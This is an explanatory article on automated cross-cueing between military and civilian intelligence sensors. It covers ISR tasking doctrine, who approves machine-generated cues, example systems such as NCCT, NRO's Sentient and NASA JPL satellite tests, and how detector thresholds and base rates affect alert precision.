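# Automated cross-cueing between intelligence sensors and human approval of tasking

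## How intelligence sensors are tasked

Cross-cueing means using one intelligence sensor's detection to point a different sensor at the same place or object. For example, a radar satellite detects an unknown ship, and a camera on another satellite then photographs it. Staff can do all of this by hand, passing requests from desk to desk. Software can also do part of it, using machine learning to find the object in the first sensor's data and then drafting the request for a second look. Whether a person approves each request or only the rule behind it is important because sensors are scarce, and using one on a target takes time away from others.

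Human approval of tasking is part of an older system for deciding where sensors point, which armed forces call intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Most of what the public knows about this system comes from doctrine, armed forces' official guidance for their own staffs. Doctrine describes how the work should be done, and most records of how it was done are classified. Two documents give the fullest open accounts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) is a doctrine note that describes itself as exploratory and includes ideas "not yet wholly agreed". The American one is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint and National Intelligence Support to Military Operations* (2017), which may have a successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) still listed the 2017 edition in January 2025, alongside a newer general publication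 on joint intelligence from May 2022. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart from that March, only holders of a military access card can view current editions online.

### What each sensor sees and misses

Intelligence staffs group their sources into collection disciplines, each made up of sources that work in a similar way. The most familiar is imagery. An optical camera records reflected light and produces a picture that almost anyone can read, but cloud blocks its view and it records little in the dark. Radar sends out its own pulses and measures the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite into an image of the ground or sea. These images are harder to read, and a ship may appear as little more than a cluster of bright points. Another kind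 of radar, the moving target indicator, detects moving objects but gives only a rough idea of what they are.

Signals intelligence intercepts communications and other electronic emissions. It can locate a transmitter and sometimes reveal what its owner intends, which a picture cannot. But it collects nothing from a target that keeps radio silence, and as the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out, a receiver cannot pick up equipment that transmits outside its frequency range. Human intelligence comes from people, through informants, patrols and interviews. It can also reveal intent if the source has access to someone who knows it.

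The disciplines' gaps differ enough that one can supply what another misses. The *Commander's Handbook for Persistent Surveillance*, a non-authoritative guide issued by U.S. Joint Forces Command in June 2011, quotes a 2008 article by Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell that makes this point. They wrote that signals intelligence may locate a target without showing who it is, video can follow someone without identifying them, and a human source may know the plan but not the precise position. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a tank, which a camera can show, an infrared sensor can detect by its heat, and a signals receiver can detect by its radios. Moving target radar can detect the tank on the road, and synthetic aperture radar can detect it when it is parked. The ministry advises using several of these sensors because the crew will be trying to hide from all of them.

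A second trade-off is between coverage and detail. The UK note describes four levels of information a sensor can provide about an object. To detect is to determine that something is present; to recognise is to make out its broad type, such as a motor vehicle; to classify is to narrow that type, say to a car; and to identify is to name the make and model. Each higher level requires more detail, which reduces the area the sensor can cover.

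It makes sense to search an ocean with a wide-coverage sensor and save a narrower, more detailed one for whatever the search detects, even though some detections will be mistakes. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that two satellite sensors each record an image 10,000 pixels wide. If each pixel covers 10 metres, the image spans 100 kilometres and a 200-metre ship takes up 20 pixels, enough to detect it and perhaps to recognise a large vessel. If each pixel covers half a metre, the ship takes up 400 pixels and an analyst can make out hatches and cranes, but the image spans only 5 kilometres. Matching the first image's width would take twenty of these side by side, which is impractical for a wide search.

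### One request, from question to report

Doctrine divides work with intelligence sensors into five activities: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate (TCPED). The UK Ministry of Defence warns that these are neither a linear sequence nor a cycle, and staffs may run several at once. A single request still passes through them in a recognisable order.

A naval commander might want to know whether anyone is threatening an undersea cable. No sensor can determine that, so the intelligence staff turn the question into something observable: whether large ships are lingering near the cable, and whose they are. Under the UK note, requirements should be "tightly bound in time, space and on the electromagnetic spectrum", so the request might be for all vessels longer than 100 metres in a given box of sea, once a day for two weeks, with results within three hours of each pass.

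A request for information goes to a collection manager, who turns information needs into collection requests and ranks them. In the UK account, the staff doing this job first check that the request is complete and comes from someone entitled to make it. They look for existing or planned collection that would already answer it, and merge requests if two headquarters have asked for the same thing. They send back anything vague or unachievable, with advice on how to fix it. They then prioritise the remaining requests according to the commander's stated aims.

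The manager then matches the target to a sensor. Cloud is common over this stretch of sea and the box is large, so the manager looks for a radar satellite. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have managers compare the target's features and distance with what each sensor can do, rule out sensors that weather, terrain or enemy action would defeat, and then check which of the rest are available. The manager also adds up the time needed to select the sensor, transmit the order, prepare the mission, collect, process and analyse the data, and send out the result. If the result would arrive after the "latest time information is of value", the collection is not worth making.

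Ranking matters because there are almost never enough sensors to meet every request. Managers assign sensors in order of priority until none are left, and the remaining requests get none, however reasonable they are. An aircraft may still cover a few minor targets on its way to an important one, and a manager can ask a higher or neighbouring headquarters for help.

On large operations, a joint collection management board, with members from the intelligence and operations staffs, settles competing claims on sensors. In the American system, the commander approves the resulting collection plan. The British equivalent of this plan is a collection task list, which the UK Ministry of Defence treats as the authoritative document for the operation. The unit that controls the radar satellite receives the list, fits the cable task into its schedule, and issues the order.

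The satellite passes over and records radar echoes, which processing turns into an image. An analyst or a program then extracts meaning from the image, a step called exploitation. The UK note divides this step into marking what is there, with a level of confidence, and then putting it in context. The first part might identify eleven ships. The second might show that ten of them match vessels broadcasting their identity by radio, while the eleventh matches none and has barely moved since the previous day. Dissemination delivers this to the headquarters. The collection manager then checks whether it answered the question, and if it did not, the requirement goes back on the list.

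### Deciding what is needed and running the sensor

That story combines two jobs that doctrine on both sides of the Atlantic separates. Collection requirements management decides what information to collect and in what order of importance. Collection operations management decides which sensor to use, when, and with what tactics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that one person may do both jobs in a small headquarters and that the distinction can disappear in practice.

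Authority is separate from both jobs. The American term for it is collection management authority, which is the right to set and validate a theatre's collection priorities and to issue guidance for tasking its sensors. One leader holds it, normally the intelligence director of the regional command, who can delegate it to a subordinate commander. Collection managers draft requests but, according to the 2017 publication, generally do not exercise this authority.

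The right to set priorities does not give a commander control of the hardware. American doctrine distinguishes collection assets, which belong to or support the commander, from collection resources, which belong to someone else. The commander can task an asset, but to use a resource the staff must submit a request through the chain of command of whoever controls it. The doctrine advises them to request information rather than a particular sensor, so that the owner can substitute another.

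The US Army divides responsibility for sensor tasking between two staff sections. Under the field manual *Information Collection* (23 April 2012), the intelligence staff validate requirements and recommend sensors, while the operations officer tasks the sensors and retasks them when necessary. *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (19 August 2014) keeps this division and specifies that tasking takes the form of orders. The staff who most want the information therefore do not commit the sensors themselves, so every request gets a second review, which slows tasking somewhat.

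### Planned and urgent tasking

The tasking described so far happens when staff have time to plan. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this deliberate tasking and distinguishes it from two faster kinds. Ad hoc tasking adds an urgent request to an already issued task list before the mission starts. Dynamic tasking redirects a sensor during the mission, when it is already working on something else.

The procedure is therefore shorter. A British unit can make a dynamic request in a standard eight-line format, usually through a secure chat between the requester, the controllers of the aircraft or other platform, and the operations staff. An "empowered" collection operations manager weighs the new task against the commander's priorities and the current plan, then approves or rejects it. Under the note, standing procedures must state the limits of the manager's authority and when to refer a decision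 upward. Staff must also record the decision, afterwards if necessary.

Dynamic retasking takes a sensor away from the user it was assigned to. During a long surveillance mission, U.S. Joint Forces Command expects three parties to agree to the change: the unit running the mission, the unit with the new request, and the managers of the sensor. They should ask how the new need compares with the commander's critical requirements, how long the sensor would be away, and whether another sensor could do the job almost as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want a quick assessment of what the change would gain and lose.

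It is harder to say how well this worked in the field. The foreword to the 2011 handbook, signed by an American general, called the process for persistent surveillance at the time "ad-hoc, cumbersome, and unresponsive". This is an old assessment by an official of his own organisation, but it suggests that the orderly charts in the manuals partly showed how the process was meant to work rather than how it did.

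### From tip to cue to tasking

The eleventh ship now needs a closer look, because the radar image used to find it cannot show what kind of vessel it is or whether there is cable-cutting gear on deck. Getting from the radar detection to an optical photograph takes three steps.

A tip is an alert that something may merit another look, such as "Unidentified large vessel, stationary, two kilometres from the cable." It does not include a request for anyone in particular to act.

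The second is a cue, a request to point a specific sensor at the subject of the tip. It has to contain more than the tip did. A ship making 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, so if this one gets under way, it could leave a 5-kilometre image centred on its old position in less than six minutes. A useful cue therefore gives a predicted position, a deadline for the picture and the reason for wanting it.

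The third is tasking, the authorised order that commits the camera. Before the order is issued, someone with the authority to approve it has to decide that the unknown ship matters more than whatever the camera would otherwise have photographed, which might be a port or an airfield that another headquarters has been waiting on for days. If they refuse, the cue lapses and the satellite keeps to its plan. If they approve, the schedule changes, the camera takes its picture, and the new image goes through processing and exploitation like any other. The effect of a delay in approval depends on when the satellite is due to pass. A half-hour delay makes no difference if the pass is two hours away, but the picture is lost if the pass is in twenty minutes.

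Official usage does not always match these definitions. The UK Ministry of Defence also treats a tip as a broadcast that nobody has to act on, but it describes a cue as usually "time bound and directive" because the units involved have agreed a "contract" beforehand. In one of its examples, a radar aircraft warns a protected site of anything that comes within 5 kilometres, and an aircraft with a video camera then investigates. The second sensor moves without a new decision because people made that decision when they planned the mission. U.S. Joint Forces Command uses "tipping" to mean initiating collection by another sensor, which is closer to what others mean by cueing, and admits that its terms may not be standard across the Department of Defense.

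If "cue" can mean either a request or an order, a statement that a system "automatically cues" a second sensor leaves open whether anyone approved the collection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2017 that cueing, tasking and collection "may be semiautomatic" in some cases to speed things up, but the passage does not specify which steps a person still performs.

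## What counts as automated cross-cueing

A claim that a system "automatically cues" a second sensor is vague about more than approval. Software might find the ship, write the request for a photograph or move the camera, and a vendor could fairly call any one of these automatic. A system does automated cross-cueing only if it meets three conditions:

1. A machine makes the first detection, or interprets the data that contain it.
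2. A machine generates the cue.
3. A different sensor is to respond.

In automated cross-cueing, software would pick the unknown ship near the cable out of the radar image, write the cue and address it to the camera on the other satellite. The process is only partly automated if an analyst spots the ship and software fills in the form, or if software spots the ship and an analyst decides to ask for a photograph.

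The definition does not depend on human approval. A system qualifies even if every cue needs an officer's approval and the officer rejects most of them. Who approves the cues, and when, is a separate question for each system. The definition also doesn't require machine learning, because a machine can make a detection using a fixed rule, such as "report any transmission in this frequency band".

For approval, the most important condition is that the cue goes to a different sensor, because accepting it usually takes that sensor away from another user. A sensor that adjusts its own aim mostly disrupts its own mission. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory makes a similar distinction for science satellites. It uses "self cueing" for a spacecraft that redirects its own sensing during a single pass, and "cross cueing" when one sensor's data drive the tasking of another satellite.

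### Fusion, tracking and weapons

Data fusion combines data that sensors have already collected. In the cable example, matching the eleven radar detections against ships' identity broadcasts was fusion, which produced the tip but did not move any sensor. The same software often does both fusion and cueing, because a system has to combine its existing data to work out what is missing, then add the new picture to that data. As a result, descriptions of fusion products can easily suggest cueing. A good test for cueing is whether the software sends a message that would make a sensor collect something it was not already going to collect.

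Tracking a target with one sensor is not cross-cueing. Software can keep a truck in the frame of a drone's video camera by detecting the truck many times a second and issuing a pointing command each time, but every command goes to the same camera. If the truck drives out of range and the software requests that a second drone's camera take over, that request is cross-cueing.

Software can send a target's position to a weapon as easily as to a camera. Armed forces call the path from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain, and cross-cueing often happens near the start of it. A mistaken strike can do far more harm than a mistaken cue. If the ship near the cable is a freighter with a broken engine, the cue produces an unneeded photograph, but a strike could kill the crew. An armed drone is awkward to classify because it carries both a camera and missiles. A cue that turns its camera is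 cross-cueing, and the decision to fire is separate, even if the same operators make it a minute later. A bad cue can still lead to a strike, however.

### Aircraft that cued each other by rule

The U.S. Air Force set out to build automated cross-cueing after the 1999 air war over Kosovo. Serbian forces had moved at night and transmitted for only seconds at a time, according to AIN's *L-3 ComCept Has Made Data Fusion a Reality*, an aviation trade article. Signals aircraft could not locate a transmitter that quickly. General John Jumper, a senior Air Force commander, wanted the whole kill chain to take no more than ten minutes. Carson (2004), in *Networked Sensors Aid Targeting*, blamed the delays on separate, closed sensor networks, which meant that analysts had to piece the fragments together, usually over tens of minutes. Carson was an Air Force public affairs officer, so this is the service's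 own case for the system it was developing.

That system, Network Centric Collaborative Targeting (NCCT), began as a technology demonstration in 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signal Strength*. It was meant to let aircraft exchange detections machine to machine, without waiting for analysts to pass them on.

Each type of aircraft reported its data in its own format, so the engineers gave each one an interface module and converted the reports into a common internet protocol. The reports went to a central computer, the network controller. Suppose an enemy air-defence radar switches on. A Rivet Joint, an American aircraft that collects signals, measures a line of bearing, which gives the direction of the transmission but not its distance. The controller sorts the report and cues the other aircraft to search along that line. A second receiver in a different place gets its own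 bearing, and the radar should be close to where the two lines cross. Software then merges the reports that seem to belong to one object into a "composite track", which appears on screens across the network.

The designers wanted imaging sensors in the network too because bearings from signals sensors are imprecise at long range. At 200 kilometres, a one-degree error puts the bearing off by about 3.5 kilometres, which is accurate enough to show another sensor where to look but not to identify which vehicle is transmitting. Imaging radar locates objects more precisely but would take a long time to search the whole area. AIN describes the benefit as combining the speed of signals sensors with the accuracy of imaging ones. The composite track is fusion, while the alert that sends a second aircraft's sensor to look along the bearing is cross-cueing.

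In Carson's account, a commander sets criteria for an area, including the potential targets, and has the intelligence staff arrange the sensor network to match. The sensors then share information "without human intervention". This looks like standing approval, in which a person approves the rule rather than each cue, but Carson's phrase is about sharing information, and the aircraft had crews on board. Neither Carson nor AIN explains whether a sensor turned automatically when an alert arrived or an operator read the alert and turned it. The U.S. Air Force's *Network Centric Collaborative Targeting* (2009), a budget document from that May, lists "data rules of interaction" among the software's components but does not give the rules. These accounts therefore don't show how much a machine could commit without human approval.

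There is fairly good evidence that NCCT existed and worked in at least a basic way. In the summer of 2004, the developers linked five platforms during an exercise at the Nellis test range: a U-2 spy plane, a Rivet Joint, a Joint STARS ground-surveillance radar aircraft, a classified reconnaissance satellite, and an aircraft standing in for a drone. The evidence on how well it worked is much weaker. ComCept, the contractor that led the industry team, claimed that NCCT cut the time needed to detect and identify targets by more than 90 percent. The company's account, published alongside Carson's article, does not give the number of trials, the baseline times, or how many cues sent a sensor to look at nothing. Without the number of false cues, readers cannot rule out that the faster system could also have wasted collection faster.

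NCCT moved beyond the demonstration. Deborah Mitta, its chief engineer, told a conference (apparently in April 2008) that two Rivet Joints already had the interfaces and that she expected an operational capability that summer. The 2009 budget document calls NCCT a program of record (an established programme with its own funding) and shows operating and maintenance funding rising from zero in 2008 to an estimated $21.3 million in 2010. This funding suggests that the service probably expected to use the system, but it does not show how often one aircraft's detection redirected another's sensor.

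The first version was also narrower than the descriptions from 2004 suggest. Mitta said the Air Force was concentrating on signals intelligence and hoped to add other kinds of data later. One signals aircraft cueing another still meets the definition, because the sensors are different. But both depend on the target transmitting, so neither can detect a radar once it switches off.

NCCT was also close to the boundary with weapons. Its planned participants included the Predator, a drone that could carry missiles. The same budget line paid for Project Suter software, which addressed both intelligence collection and "kinetic/non-kinetic" options, the military's term for physical attack and other methods such as electronic attack. Because the sensor network and the strike planning shared a programme, it is harder for an outsider to tell where cueing ended.

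### Sentient

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, developed a more ambitious system called Sentient. The agency described the system's purpose in two short, partly redacted papers that it released in February 2019. *Sentient Program* (2019), a two-page NRO summary, calls it a research and development programme that provides an "automated tipping and cueing system". The agency justifies the programme by saying that demands for intelligence were growing while staff numbers were falling.

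The other paper is a page of talking points from September 2016, in which the NRO (2019) divides Sentient into four core functions:

- Data ingest and processing brings together the information already available about a situation.
- Sense-making works out what that information means and what else would help.
- Orchestrated collection looks for the best combination of sensors to fill the gaps.
- The framework and human/machine interface governs how people and the system interact.

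In the cable example, the ingest function would take in the radar image and the identity broadcasts. Sense-making would find that one ship is unidentified and that a photograph or an intercepted transmission could identify it. Orchestrated collection would then choose which sensors to request. Sense-making is mostly fusion, and cross-cueing begins with orchestrated collection. Because the NRO treats these as separate functions, its papers are clearer evidence of cueing than a general claim to combine intelligence sources would be.

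The summary adds a preparatory step called problem decomposition, in which somebody documents the signs to look for in a given intelligence problem, the sensors that might detect them and the strategies for aiming those sensors. The result is a "mission thread". A headquarters staff does similar work when it turns a commander's question into something a sensor can observe, but software can act on a mission thread repeatedly.

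What the analysts do after that is less clear. According to the talking points, Sentient involves them "throughout the cycle" while tasking, collection and processing take place "at machine speed". It is hard to see how both could be true if a person had to approve every cue, since tasking would then go only as fast as that person could read. According to the summary, the NRO trained users to develop mission threads, monitor alerts and find the imagery that Sentient had collected. It also gave analysts a visual interface to help them "understand the automated decisions". None of this involves accepting or rejecting a cue. The most natural reading is that people approve the mission thread in advance and see the results afterwards. However, the papers do not rule out that a collection manager outside the system still had to approve each request.

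The redactions add to the uncertainty. The NRO marked them with two Freedom of Information Act exemptions, one for classified national security information and one for information that another law protects. In the summary, one redaction removes the end of a sentence about using "various tactical and national sensors" to support tactical operations. The missing words might have explained which other forces could receive Sentient's cues. The remaining text does not name any satellite or aircraft, give an accuracy figure, or report how often Sentient had tasked anything.

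Sentient's design meets all three conditions. The source is unusually direct, because the agency wrote these papers for people with security clearances, not for the public. But they are talking points, which are meant to persuade even inside a secret agency, and they describe a research programme's aims rather than record its operations.

In May 2026 the NRO's director, Chris Scolese, told an intelligence conference in Colorado that the agency was using AI, machine learning and automation to deliver data from several intelligence sources "at machine speed and global scale". *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026) lists the uses he gave for AI, which include spotting faults in space and ground systems, generating test procedures, reviewing technical documents and speeding up contracts. It does not mention Sentient or automated tasking. Scolese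 applied the phrase "machine speed" to delivering data, whereas in 2016 the NRO had applied it to tasking and collection.

Scolese also said that the agency needed to look inside the "black box" of AI to verify a model's outputs and understand how it reached them. He was speaking about AI across the agency, which had added more than 200 satellites in two years, and he did not say in that remark how anyone checks a cue.

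### A satellite that cued itself

NASA's Dynamic Targeting is much better documented, but it only superficially resembles automated cross-cueing. According to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the first flight test took place in mid-July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. The satellite imaged the area ahead on its path, analysed the images and selected where to point in less than 90 seconds, "without any human involvement". "Targeting" here means aiming a scientific instrument, and the purpose of the test was to avoid photographing clouds.

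*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite chooses where to point its camera. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the area it is about to fly over, some 500 kilometres ahead. While it tilts back, a neural network identifies cloud in the image. The software adds up the cloud in different parts of the scene, from one side of the satellite's path to the other, and chooses the clearest part. It then looks up the sideways angle needed to view that part in a table computed beforehand on the ground, and the satellite takes its picture. If there is too much cloud, the software can cancel the picture.

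The orbit sets the time limit. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, a 45-degree tilt gives the satellite 74 seconds before it is over the area it photographed. In an earlier paper about the planned test, *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) wrote that satellites can normally take minutes to read out an image. That would have used up all the available time, so the team read out only a sample of the data. They also had to allow for the Earth's rotation, which moves the ground at the equator by almost 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. A cue for a moving ship must similarly allow for the ship's movement.

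No person was involved during those 90 seconds, but people had trained the cloud classifier, computed the table of angles and chosen what the satellite should look for. The evidence that the test took place is strong, because it comes from the engineers who ran it and they are open about what went wrong. For instance, tilting the camera misaligned its colour bands, so they switched to a single-band classifier. They do not state in their flight report how often the classifier was right.

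Dynamic Targeting does not meet the definition, because CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, which both made the detection and took the second picture. JPL calls this self-cueing. NASA's diagram of the concept shows a separate lookahead sensor, which CogniSAT-6 lacks. A test can therefore run without human involvement and still not involve taking a sensor away from someone else, which is what makes approval contentious.

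The Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 is closer to the boundary. It carries a visible-light sensor that detects cloud ahead and a spectrometer that measures greenhouse gases. According to Chien and colleagues, the satellite uses data from the first sensor to aim the spectrometer at clear sky. Two sensors are involved, so it meets the three conditions, although JPL would still class it as self-cueing because both are on one spacecraft. It is a very mild case because the two instruments serve the same mission and a mistake about a cloud would lose only one measurement.

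Many satellites cannot turn quickly enough to do this. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), a study of how to aim instruments at volcanic plumes, notes that highly agile sensors are rare. A satellite that cannot turn in time could instead alert one following it, which would clearly be cross-cueing. JPL says that earlier projects, which it calls sensorwebs, used one sensor's data to task another satellite for volcanoes, floods and wildfires.

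JPL is attempting this on a larger scale with Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), which formally started in the summer of 2025. NASA's *FAME* describes sensors that would coordinate with each other and trigger follow-up observations without "continuous human intervention". JPL planned to have the software on 7 spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, and hopes to reach 60 by the summer of 2028. *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* (Byrne, 2026), a company announcement from April 2026, gives the aim as more than 50. FAME would meet all three conditions if it works as planned, but the 2025 cloud test is not evidence that one satellite can task another.

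### Recognising a scene is not cueing a sensor

In April 2026, JPL and the company Loft Orbital tested their NAVI-Orbital software on the satellite YAM-9. The software uses Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret images and text. The preprint *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes the test as the first in which such a model worked entirely on board a satellite, as far as its authors know. An operator writes in plain English what to look for, and the model classifies each scene, describes it and answers questions about it.

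NAVI-Orbital's terminology is confusing. The researchers say that an operator can "re-task" the system by sending a new prompt, but this changes what the software looks for in an image without committing a sensor to a new collection. The system also has an "orchestrator", which passes work between the software that analyses images and the software that answers the operator's questions. In intelligence collection, an orchestrator decides which further collection would be most useful, but NAVI-Orbital's does not. According to ScienceAlert, a science news site, Loft Orbital imagines satellites that watch a coastline and report back only when they detect something like an oil spill. Such a report would be a tip, which someone would still have to turn into a cue for another sensor.

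NAVI-Orbital therefore meets only the condition that a machine interprets the data. Neither the preprint's abstract nor ScienceAlert's account mentions a second sensor. The evidence on recognition is also limited. In a ground test, the model correctly classified 88.16 percent of 7,960 images, but the categories were broad, such as beach, mountain and residential area. Finding one unidentified ship in a large area of sea is a different task. By the time of ScienceAlert's report, the team had made only two live captures in orbit. The researchers had not tested deliberately misleading prompts, and they call their work "a feasibility result".

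China's Air Target Agent System is the hardest of these to judge because the public claims about it are so broad. Researchers at the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled it in April 2026, according to Kong's *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (*South China Morning Post*, May 2026). The system uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to direct image-analysis tools. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) adds that the researchers' study appeared in the journal of the Space Engineering University, which the Chinese military runs. That connection makes a military purpose plausible, but it does not show that the armed forces use the system.

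Kong applies the phrase "without human intervention" to software that breaks a task into parts, selects algorithms, coordinates the work and recovers when a step fails. The software can do all of this with a satellite image that is already on a server. If one detection algorithm crashes, for example, the software can switch to another without a person's help and without any sensor moving. The lead researcher, Wang Lei, claims advantages over older methods such as faster execution and better recovery from errors, which also concern processing. These are the researchers' claims about their own system, and Wang describes deployment in larger, real applications as something for the future.

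Kong writes that the system can draw conclusions from what it sees and "act on them autonomously". This might include sending a cue to another satellite, or it might only mean choosing the next algorithm to run. If Kong's claims are accurate, the Air Target Agent System meets the condition that a machine interprets the detection. Showing that it does cross-cueing would require evidence that the software generated a request and addressed it to a second sensor.

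## How machine learning detects something worth a second look

When a machine makes the first detection, a model analyses the sensor data and scores each candidate, and the software raises a tip if the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. The score may measure how closely something resembles a known object, how much a scene has changed from its usual state, or how far a ship has strayed from its predicted position. Each type of score needs different training data and produces different errors.

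### Recognising a known object

A recogniser learns from labelled examples. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on about 12,000 square tiles cut from 68 optical satellite scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts, in which an expert had marked the vessels and their types. During training, software adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the expert's labels. Given a new tile, the trained network draws a box around each suspected vessel and assigns it a type and a score from 0 to 1. The program discards every box that scores below a set threshold and reports the rest. The team wanted to choose which parts of an image a satellite should send to the ground, but the same output could start a cue.

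In the cable example, a network trained on radar images would search for large ships in this way. It would typically err by mistaking a drilling platform, small island or similar object for a ship, because these produce a similar cluster of bright points. It can also find a real ship but get its type wrong. The network that Goudemant and colleagues trained misidentified the type of about one in seven of the vessels it found, which would be a problem for a commander who had asked only about tankers.

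### Detecting a change

A change detector needs a record of ordinary activity. *The Collection Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that machine learning will help intelligence agencies establish baselines of normal behaviour and alert staff to departures from them. The brief reports expert opinion and does not measure how well this works.

*An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) describes one method. Suppose a satellite photographs a naval base every day. A network called an autoencoder turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its main features. The software averages the lists from past images, measures how far today's list is from that average, and raises a tip if the distance passes a threshold. Nobody has to label threats in advance, so the method can catch something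 that no one thought to look for. But the distance shows only how unusual the image is, so the typical false alert is a real change that doesn't matter. For example, fresh snow might increase the distance as much as a submarine leaving port.

A simpler approach is to compare lists of objects. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, tested this on CogniSAT-6, the satellite that JPL used for its cloud test. The satellite photographs an anchorage, finds the ships and stores their positions and sizes. It photographs the anchorage again, usually two or three days later, and tries to match each ship to a stored one of similar size within a kilometre. It treats the matched ships as unmoved and reports only the others, which may be new arrivals.

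The team ran the software on the ground with seven pairs of images and in orbit with three. For all but one pair of images, the software made more than 80 percent of the plausible ship pairings, and more than 80 percent of the pairings it made were plausible. "Plausible" means only that the size and position matched. When the team checked the pairings against the ships' radio identities, the share of correct ones fell as low as a third. In a crowded anchorage, a similar ship can take the place of one that has left, and the software then reports no change. Position errors make a stationary ship look new. For two images of Port Said, poor positioning left the software with no correct pairings until the team removed one of its filters. The team scored the pairings rather than the alerts, so the test doesn't show what share of the "new" ships had really just arrived.

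### Predicting a position

Weissman and colleagues also built a trigger from forecasts. They trained a model called TrAISformer to predict a ship's position from its recent track, using about nine weeks of ships' position broadcasts off the US East Coast, then tested it on broadcasts from later in the same month. The average error was 1.5 kilometres after one hour, 2.8 after two and 7.2 after six. The high-resolution camera in the cable example records an image 5 kilometres wide, so a ship stays in the frame if it is within about 2.5 kilometres of the predicted position in each direction. A one-hour forecast would usually be accurate enough to aim that camera, but a six-hour one usually would not.

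The same forecast can produce an alert. The software compares each ship's actual position with the one predicted an hour earlier and raises a tip if they are more than 3 kilometres apart. On 30 March 2024 this rule produced four tips. Such a gap may mean that a ship is behaving suspiciously, or that it has slowed down to wait for a pilot. The rule also depends on broadcasts, so it doesn't work for a ship that has switched off its transmitter.

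The typical error in using a forecast to aim a sensor is to put too much confidence in a single position. *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* (2026) argues that software for assessing collision risk needs a range of positions the ship could reach, and warns that common ways of estimating the range can mislead. Published figures can also understate a forecast's error. According to *Protocol before progress* (2026), the usual figure for TrAISformer comes from the best of 16 sampled forecasts for each ship. A collection manager can't choose the best of 16 without knowing where the ship went. If Weissman and colleagues scored their version in the same way, a single forecast would be less accurate than their figures suggest.

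### Ten ships in ten thousand

Four quantities determine how many of a detector's alerts are worth acting on:

- Detection probability is the share of the things sought that the detector flags. Machine-learning researchers usually call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant objects that the detector wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are what the detector is looking for.
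- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a region and 10 of them are of interest, which is a base rate of 0.1 percent. A detector with a detection probability of 90 percent flags 9 of the 10. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. Only 9 of the about 109 alerts are correct, so precision is about 8 percent.

It is easy to assume that a 1 percent false-alarm rate makes 99 percent of alerts correct. But the rate is a share of the irrelevant ships, and there are 999 of those for every ship of interest. With *d* for detection probability, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is:

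precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table shows what happens when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detector finds all 10 ships | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 ships of interest instead of 10 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

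Finding every ship of interest barely improves precision, because almost all the alerts come from the other ships. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold helps much more, although slightly more than half the alerts are still wrong. Raising the base rate tenfold has nearly the same effect. Staff can therefore improve precision without a better detector by searching only where ships of interest are more common, such as close to the cable.

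### Choosing a threshold

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also some true ones. In the 10,000-ship example, a stricter threshold that cut false alerts from 100 to 10 might also cut true alerts from 9 to 6. Precision would then be 38 percent, but the detector would miss four ships of interest instead of one.

Goudemant and colleagues measured this trade-off on a processor board similar to those that engineers are considering for satellites. At a threshold of 0.30, the detector missed 24 percent of vessels, and about 14 percent of its detections were false. At 0.10, it missed 17 percent of vessels, but 25 percent of its detections were false. They preferred the lower threshold for deciding what to send to the ground, because a missed vessel cannot be recovered later, while a false alarm only wastes transmission capacity.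 The choice might be different for cueing, where a false alarm can occupy a second sensor.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 is a 90 percent probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. A model can be good at ranking likely ships above unlikely ones and still give scores that are much too high or too low.

Goudemant and colleagues converted their network's calculations to 8-bit integers, which are less precise than the numbers it had used in training, so that it could run on the processor board. The converted network gave lower scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found. With the threshold kept at 0.30, it missed 394 vessels, compared with 267 before the conversion. Both versions processed the same images, so the probability that each object was a ship had not changed.

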